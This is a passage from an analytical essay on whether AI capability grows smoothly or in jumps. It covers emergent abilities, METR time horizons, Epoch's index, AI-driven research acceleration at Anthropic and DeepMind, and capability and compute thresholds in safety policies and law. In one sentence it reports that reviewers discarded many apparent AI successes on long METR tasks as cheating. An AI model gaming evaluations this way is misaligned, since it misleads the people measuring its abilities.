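*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of bottleneck in other tasks. It compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a set of public language models with saved copies from many points in training. Abilities such as continuing a pattern appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Some small models never acquired them.

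The researchers then took the attention patterns from just after a jump and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy could already do the rest of the task and lacked only the right attention patterns.

### Predicting a jump

One attention head has to form before the other is useful, so its formation might serve as a warning of the jump. Howe tested this by training 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models acquired the copying ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each run, the first head crossed a set level about 975 steps earlier, roughly 15% of the run. A rule based on this and calibrated on half the runs predicted the time of the jump to within a 300-step window in all of the other 15.

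Training loss was much less useful. It ranked the runs just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, by which time the jump had practically begun. Howe then applied the rule, without further changes, to new runs. It succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

He also tested for false alarms by training networks that were blocked from acquiring the ability. The rule gave none at first. But when he designed a language in which the first head was useful for another purpose, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. Combining the head's progress with early signs of copying fixed this. The warning therefore depends heavily on understanding the mechanism. Similarly, Fermi could trust his neutron counts because he knew what they meant for k.

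Snell and colleagues' method requires less knowledge of the mechanism. They took models that did no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than ordinary models do, and more examples made this happen earlier. The researchers repeated the process with fewer and fewer examples, so they could extrapolate to the point where a model would succeed with hardly any.

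In the best cases, the method predicted an ability that would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That gives up to a year's warning to a developer who quadruples training computation every year. The method works only for tasks that somebody has thought of and can collect examples for, so it would miss an ability that nobody was looking for, the case that worries safety researchers most.

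Task scores are still difficult to forecast in general. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast them, partly because performance curves vary so much in shape that no single formula fits them all.

### From one skill to many

Sudden gains in single skills don't imply a sudden gain in overall capability. For example, a model might acquire 1,000 skills during training, each abruptly and at a random moment. If the run were divided into 100 equal periods, it would acquire about ten skills in each, give or take three. Its overall score, measured as the percentage of skills acquired, would rise by about 1 point per period, give or take 0.3, which would look like steady progress on a graph.

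Baherwani and colleagues observed the same thing on a small scale. They trained a network to produce 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of its 16 inputs. The overall loss fell in visible steps, each occurring when the network learned which inputs one of the outputs needed. With thousands of outputs instead of 16, the steps would blur together. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that this is why scaling laws are smooth, with language consisting of a great many separate "quanta" that a network either has or hasn't learned. Schaeffer and colleagues called the hypothesis very interesting, although it explains emergence differently than they do.

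The argument also means that smooth scaling laws can't be used to rule out sudden gains, because the average should be smooth whether the separate skills grow smoothly or jump. El Louadi (2025) uses them this way in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, citing them as evidence that "no phase transition" has appeared in AI.

Averaging smooths the jumps only if they are small and happen at different times. If 500 of the 1,000 skills depended on the same missing component, learning it could raise the score by 50 points at once. Induction heads are a mild example. Few other single skills make a visible bump in the overall loss, but induction heads do when they form, because repeated patterns occur throughout ordinary text.

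Phase transitions in physics depend on interactions between the parts of a system. A lake freezes over because each patch of ice helps the water beside it to freeze. In a cloud of separate supercooled droplets, each droplet freezes suddenly, but the frozen share of the cloud rises gradually. To argue from jumps in individual skills to a jump in general capability, one would have to show that learning one skill helps a network learn others.

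A model can also gain many complex abilities in quick succession late in training, even while its average score rises smoothly. Suppose a task needs 20 particular skills out of the 1,000, and the model learns skills in random order. When it has half of all the skills, the chance that it has those 20 is less than one in a million. At 90% of the skills the chance is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. The model could therefore become able to do many demanding tasks, including dangerous ones, while learning the last tenth of the skills. The average score would not show this, but a developer who knew which 20 skills a dangerous task needed could count how many the model still lacked.

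## What measurements of AI progress show about speed and jumps

People debating whether AI as a whole will advance smoothly or abruptly usually borrow another word, *takeoff*. An aircraft gains speed along the runway, and its lift grows with the square of that speed. At 90% of takeoff speed the wings carry 81% of the weight, and when they carry all of it the wheels leave the ground. A real takeoff therefore has a threshold, but neither speed nor lift jumps when the aircraft reaches it.

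The economist Walt Rostow applied the word "take-off" to countries in his 1956 article "The Take-Off into Self-Sustained Growth". He thought investment in a poor economy rose from about 5% of national income to more than 10% over two or three decades, after which growth sustained itself. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802. Simon Kuznets later looked for the jump in investment in countries with usable figures and mostly didn't find it, though the countries did become rich. Economic historians now think British growth in those decades rose much more gradually than Rostow's metaphor implied.

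By 1998 Vinge was writing about a "soft take-off" for AI. Writers have argued about hard and soft take-offs ever since, often without saying what to measure.

### Takeoff by doublings

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If growth went from 3% to 100% with little in between, the takeoff would be fast.

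"Slow" is a misleading name for this. On a hyperbola that becomes infinite at date T, the four-year doubling starts eight years before T and ends four years before it. The one-year doubling starts two years before T. An economy heading for infinity within eight years would therefore count as a slow takeoff. Christiano's claim is about discontinuity and is compatible with extreme acceleration. He noted that his slow scenario could bring large changes sooner, because AI would be transforming the economy before the most powerful systems existed.

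His main reason was economic. If a slightly worse version of a very valuable AI is possible, somebody has probably already built it and is making money from it. Yudkowsky and others cite the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a precedent for a jump. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for science and technology, so those abilities could appear suddenly as a by-product, whereas companies work directly on whatever makes AI useful. This is a good answer for abilities companies are trying to produce, but it is weaker for those nobody is looking for.

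In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that smooth curves are easy to find afterwards. He said that loss had fallen smoothly as language models grew, but nobody had used this to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do. He also doubted that AI would raise world output much before the end, since regulation and slow adoption could keep capable AI out of most of the economy. If so, the world could fail Christiano's test even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly.

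Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and found one small disagreement. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, because he gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did, but both had thought it improbable.

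### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, looked for precedents in other fields. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), by Katja Grace and colleagues, compiled historical records on measures such as the height of structures and the speed of Atlantic crossings. The researchers extended each trend to the date of the next record and, if the record beat the trend, calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate would equal the excess. A record with an excess equal to 50 years of progress is a 50-year discontinuity.

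They found ten events that each clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten range from the Pyramid of Djoser to a superconductor discovered in 1987.

The first nuclear weapons are also among them. Weight for weight, the Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy as TNT, while no chemical explosive then in use released even twice as much. AI Impacts put this jump at about 7,000 years of progress, but it found no clear advance in energy per dollar because the first bombs were so expensive. The steamship *Great Eastern* is on the list because its designer chose to make it enormous. It lost money, and more than forty years passed before anyone launched a ship of greater tonnage, so a jump doesn't have to lead to faster progress afterwards.

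We can't use the counts to estimate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected to find some. The counts do show that large jumps happen, and the example of the bomb shows that whether a jump appears can depend heavily on the measure.

### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely discussed measure of AI progress. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human time is a measure of how hard a task is. The AI usually finishes several times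 faster than a person.

The table uses the horizons given by the newsletter Understanding AI. The last column is the average time per doubling since the model in the row above.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

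The doubling times get shorter, as on a hyperbola, but the last horizon is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the final entry in the last column could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3 months. METR has few tasks of that length. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), human completion times were measured for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated for the rest. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

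When METR compared different curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola did. The exponential has become steeper since. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a range from 104 to 158. This means the horizon's growth has risen from about 3.3-fold a year to about sevenfold. Growth has accelerated, but a single change to a faster exponential is still very different from hyperbolic growth.

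Part of any apparent change in the speed of AI progress may come from how progress is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier increase between GPT-4 and o1. If Fithian is right, the time horizon overstated progress in those years, and ability has accelerated more since then than the table suggests.

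METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Cheating also inflates the results on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

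Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. With the horizon doubling every 129 days, the trend predicted about seven and a half hours for Opus 4.6. Its measured horizon was twelve hours, about three months ahead of the trend. Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and within weeks she thought that guess was much too low. But the interval for Opus 4.6 goes down to 5.3 hours, barely more than Opus 4.5's horizon, so we can't tell from the data whether a jump occurred.

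*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

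In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to performance on real work. He used Epoch AI's capability index to estimate METR-style horizons for models METR hadn't measured, and got 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the frontier in September 2026. He then compared this estimate with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found it was 133 and 177 times the horizon on the companies' own work, which implies internal horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

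METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most work, so a gap in level is unsurprising. The slower growth is stronger evidence against the trend, because a constant gap would leave the trend intact. However, the data cover only four months at one company, and an extrapolated horizon is a weak basis for comparison.

### Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying equation. A model of capability *C* succeeds on a benchmark of difficulty *D* with probability

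p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α says how sharply success depends on capability. Every extra point of *C* multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, e^α. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in the odds, as with chess ratings, and a steeper line means acceleration.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up in about April 2024, when the best models' scores went from rising roughly 8 points a year to roughly 15. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures for a speed-up and reports strong evidence of one in three of them. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the measures draw heavily on both. Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not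 have sped up as much.

When progress accelerated in April 2024, the best models could manage only programming tasks of a few minutes. They can hardly have doubled the speed of research, so the acceleration is not proof that AI is improving AI. A new training method is a more likely cause, and it could have produced a one-time change of pace.

The index is also too noisy to show moderate jumps. Epoch AI gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 135.2 points in December 2024, with an uncertainty range from 124.3 to 136.9. At 15 points a year, that range covers ten months of progress.

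A high score on the index doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Even in accurate data, the growth rate of a total can rise while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows at a constant 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with the rest and grows at a constant tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold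 in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### Inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

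The public evidence of a speed-up comes mostly from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025.

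Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than the published graph alone would justify because METR saw this evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

METR's graph can be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, with the same slope before and after. He thinks the unreleased models on the graph rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. Acceleration and a modest jump may both have happened, and a handful of models is too few to separate them.

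Doubling the pace of overall AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of it, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without more computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, allows for ideas getting harder to find and guesses that it would take about ten times the labour.

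Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up from AI at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

If Cotra's reasoning is roughly right, it counts against the most severe forms of the compute bottleneck. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would limit the speed-up in algorithmic progress to a factor of 2, and a factor of 2.5 already exceeds that. This argument fails if Anthropic also gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments than before.

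Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

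That percentage helps explain how AI can write most of the code without changing the pace. Suppose AI does some share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed.

| Share of work AI does alone | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

At DeepMind's figure of 12%, the speedup would hardly be noticeable. The table excludes the help AI gives people with the other 88% of the work, so it understates the benefit. But if the share of work that AI does alone rose steadily, most of the gain in speed would still come in a steep rise near the end.

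In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may have been a reversal within weeks, but both statements could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep its pace, and AI could supply most of the extra effort while the trend stayed straight.

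### Choosing experiments

Faster programming helps less if researchers run the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its results with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts, and found that Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

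Their result supports Davidson's argument that better AI researchers would ease the compute bottleneck by choosing more informative experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5 was a little over one doubling ahead of the best human attempts, so at that rate AI probably matched them around the middle of 2026, with no visible change in the trend at that point.

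METR's staff found no use for any of the AI-designed tests. This seems to contradict *TasteVal*, but the tasks differ. Jaffe and Sherburn could score how much computing power an answer took, while METR's staff had to decide whether a test was worth having. A model might be very good at investigating a question but poor at choosing one.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people used either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random, to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. A 1.8-fold gain between two models released in the same year is large, but it comes from one task whose result a computer can measure, so we can't infer from it how much faster a whole laboratory would become.

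### Thirty-two problems in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. By AI Impacts' method, those six months brought more than 34 years of progress at the old rate.

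AI's mathematical ability need not have jumped. Suppose there are 100 open problems whose difficulties follow a bell curve, and an AI solves every problem below its level of ability. Its ability rises by one standard deviation of the difficulties every half-year.

| Half-year | Newly solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 34 | 50 |
| 4 | 34 | 84 |
| 5 | 14 | 98 |

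The number of new solutions goes from 2 to 34 in a year even though the AI improves at a constant speed. This number depends on how fast the AI's level is rising and how many problems lie just above it. If the problems' difficulties were spread four times as widely, no half-year would bring more than about ten solutions.

Famous open problems may well be bunched together in difficulty, because mathematicians have already solved the easier ones. The easiest that remain are near the limit of human ability. An AI below that level solves none of them, however quickly it is improving. Once it passes that level, it solves them as fast as its ability rises through the remaining range of difficulty. The number of solved problems therefore starts to climb near the limit of human ability, even though the AI's own rate of improvement doesn't change there.

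The backlog adds to the effect. A human expert spends years on one or two problems, while a company can run a new model on all 100 in the same month. The new model therefore solves all the problems that were within its ability but beyond the old model's at about the same time.

The gain in ability behind the burst seems to have been broad. djbinder checked another possible cause, a narrow new technique such as searching for counterexamples, and found no support for it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

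So the burst of solutions is strong evidence that AI passed the level at which the best mathematicians had been stuck, but weak evidence about how fast AI was improving at the time. If AI's ability rises steadily through a cluster of similarly hard problems, the count of new solutions will fall once the cluster runs out, and mathematicians may mistake the fall for a slowdown in AI. Problems of evenly spaced difficulty would make a better test, but nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone has solved it.

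### One-off gains and compounding gains

There is good evidence of acceleration on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's time horizon, Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of that index all show faster growth than in earlier years, and the errors critics have found affect the levels more than the trends. The evidence is much weaker for work that needs judgment. The best evidence on whether AI is causing the acceleration is METR's guess of 80% for one company, and most of the reasons for that guess are redacted.

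There is little evidence of a discontinuity. ryan_greenblatt noted in 2025 that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. The likeliest case since then is Mythos, but dprkay's reading of it requires a steeper slope as well as a jump. AI Impacts' practice of measuring discontinuities in years of progress is also almost useless for a field moving this fast. At one doubling every 129 days, a ten-year discontinuity in METR's time horizon would be a single increase of about 300 million times. That would take the horizon from twelve hours to tasks that take a person several hundred thousand years, though a far smaller jump could still leave people unprepared.

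Nobody has measured a threshold in AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, but Anthropic set that threshold as a precaution. If the returns parameter r is what matters, none of these graphs would show it crossing 1 at the time.

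The same year of faster progress is compatible with three quite different futures. Suppose research effort was growing by 65% a year, AI doubled it once, overnight, and it then kept growing at the same rate. Under the equation S = R^r, the growth rate of software doubles at first, then falls back towards its old value as the larger effort accumulates and further improvements get harder. Growth averages about 1.7 times the old rate in the first year and 1.3 times in the second, whatever the value of r. The first figure lies within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so that measurement doesn't rule out a one-off gain.

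If AI's contribution grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, progress stays at about twice the old rate. If it grows faster, each speed-up leads to another. In that case, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during its investigation.

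A second year of data should separate these accounts. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If the index moves in step with software, a one-off gain would bring the rise down to about 20 points in the year to October 2027. A steady contribution would keep it near 29, and compounding would push it well above that. The comparison works only if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate or somebody corrects for the change. It also needs harder tests, because models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

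Direct estimates of algorithmic progress would show the difference sooner, because they exclude the effect of larger training runs. METR saw Anthropic's estimates, but they are among the figures the company redacted.

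## Thresholds in safety policies and law

Nobody has measured a threshold in AI research, but companies and legislatures have written many into their rules. A nuclear pile behaves differently on either side of k = 1, but a rule's threshold doesn't have to mark a change in the thing it regulates. A speed limit of 50 km/h is useful because drivers and police can both measure speed, even though a car at 51 is hardly more dangerous than one at 49. Rules about AI mostly set limits like this, based either on what a model can do or on how much computing power was used to train it.

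### Capability thresholds

Some AI companies specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards, then test their models for those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions. One such level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company also looks for early signs that a model is approaching a level, so that it can prepare. "Critical" here refers to danger, and the word alone is not evidence that nuclear physics influenced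 the policy. Anthropic, by contrast, said when it introduced its own levels in 2023 that it had modeled them on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. For AI that improves AI, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The leading indicator for Critical is an AI research scientist better than any human, and the lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Four months at that pace would bring as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 rate, so a company that waited for the lagging indicator would be acting very late.

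### Anthropic's threshold, met by expectation

Anthropic also has two tests for automated research, described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The first is whether a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. For the second test, it must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

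The last condition, that acceleration will lead to more acceleration, is the closest to a critical point in physics because it is similar to the returns parameter r being above 1. A doubling is an arbitrary amount, and a one-off gain could produce it. The last condition is also the hardest to check.

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that it had already missed one in this way. On 10 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) announced that the company had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude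 Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The threshold in Anthropic's policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. Including expected doublings makes sense because a doubling is hard to detect early. If an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles, six months later it is only 7.5 points above its old trend. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model has been wider than 12 points, so researchers would have been working at the new pace for many months before the data clearly showed a doubling.

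However, outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The evidence it redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two, which METR calculated from the unredacted figures to be 1.97. This observed acceleration was hard to judge because nobody can measure the pace of AI research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR thought it plausible that it had.

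Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up.

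### Compute thresholds

A limit on computing power is easier to apply because the developer can work out the number of operations before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in the first stage of training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

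President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the figure remains in state law.

| Law | Operations | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
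| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California requires a safety framework only from developers above that same threshold. California's count of training compute includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs.

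EU law only presumes that a model above 10²⁵ is unusually dangerous. The developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. As with Anthropic's policy, a developer's duty can begin when it expects to cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will do so, although this forecast requires only multiplication.

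### What a fixed number of operations buys

Such a number can quickly go out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds his prediction that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in one training run.

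Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same capability would need one thirty-sixth as many operations after two years. Matching the capability of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53, would take only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations fourteen months later.

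The 36-fold figure may not apply to every developer. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small developer would then gain less from two years of new methods than a company at the frontier.

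Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the American threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. At sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress. If the threshold fell sixfold every year, it would be below 5 × 10²³ after three years and would cover far more developers. Legislators would have to choose between regulating many small organisations and ignoring models as capable as those that first worried them. New York's legislators chose to favour small developers by using a revenue test.

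Kaplan's disclosure also doesn't specify which models are above the threshold. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, that Mythos used around 10²⁷ operations. This could be right even if most Claude models used far fewer, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out. If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under California's law, but it would have to publish a report only on each new frontier model, not on its smaller models.

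The post by backslashN calls the news very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. That worry seems justified if an agreement counts only single training runs. But Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments and produce training data. A limit on a company's total use would cover this work.

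Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Their limit would stay useful longer than a limit on each model, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each activity, which is harder than counting computing operations.

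### A limit based on loss

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted to measure models by their loss after *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued for using them in shared safety standards. It proposed "common limits", based partly on loss, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) gives an example of a milestone they would need to reach first, a successor to the present practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

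Pachocki expected further transformative abilities as OpenAI's loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.70, but wrote that he didn't know what they would be. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, not an estimate of where a known danger begins.

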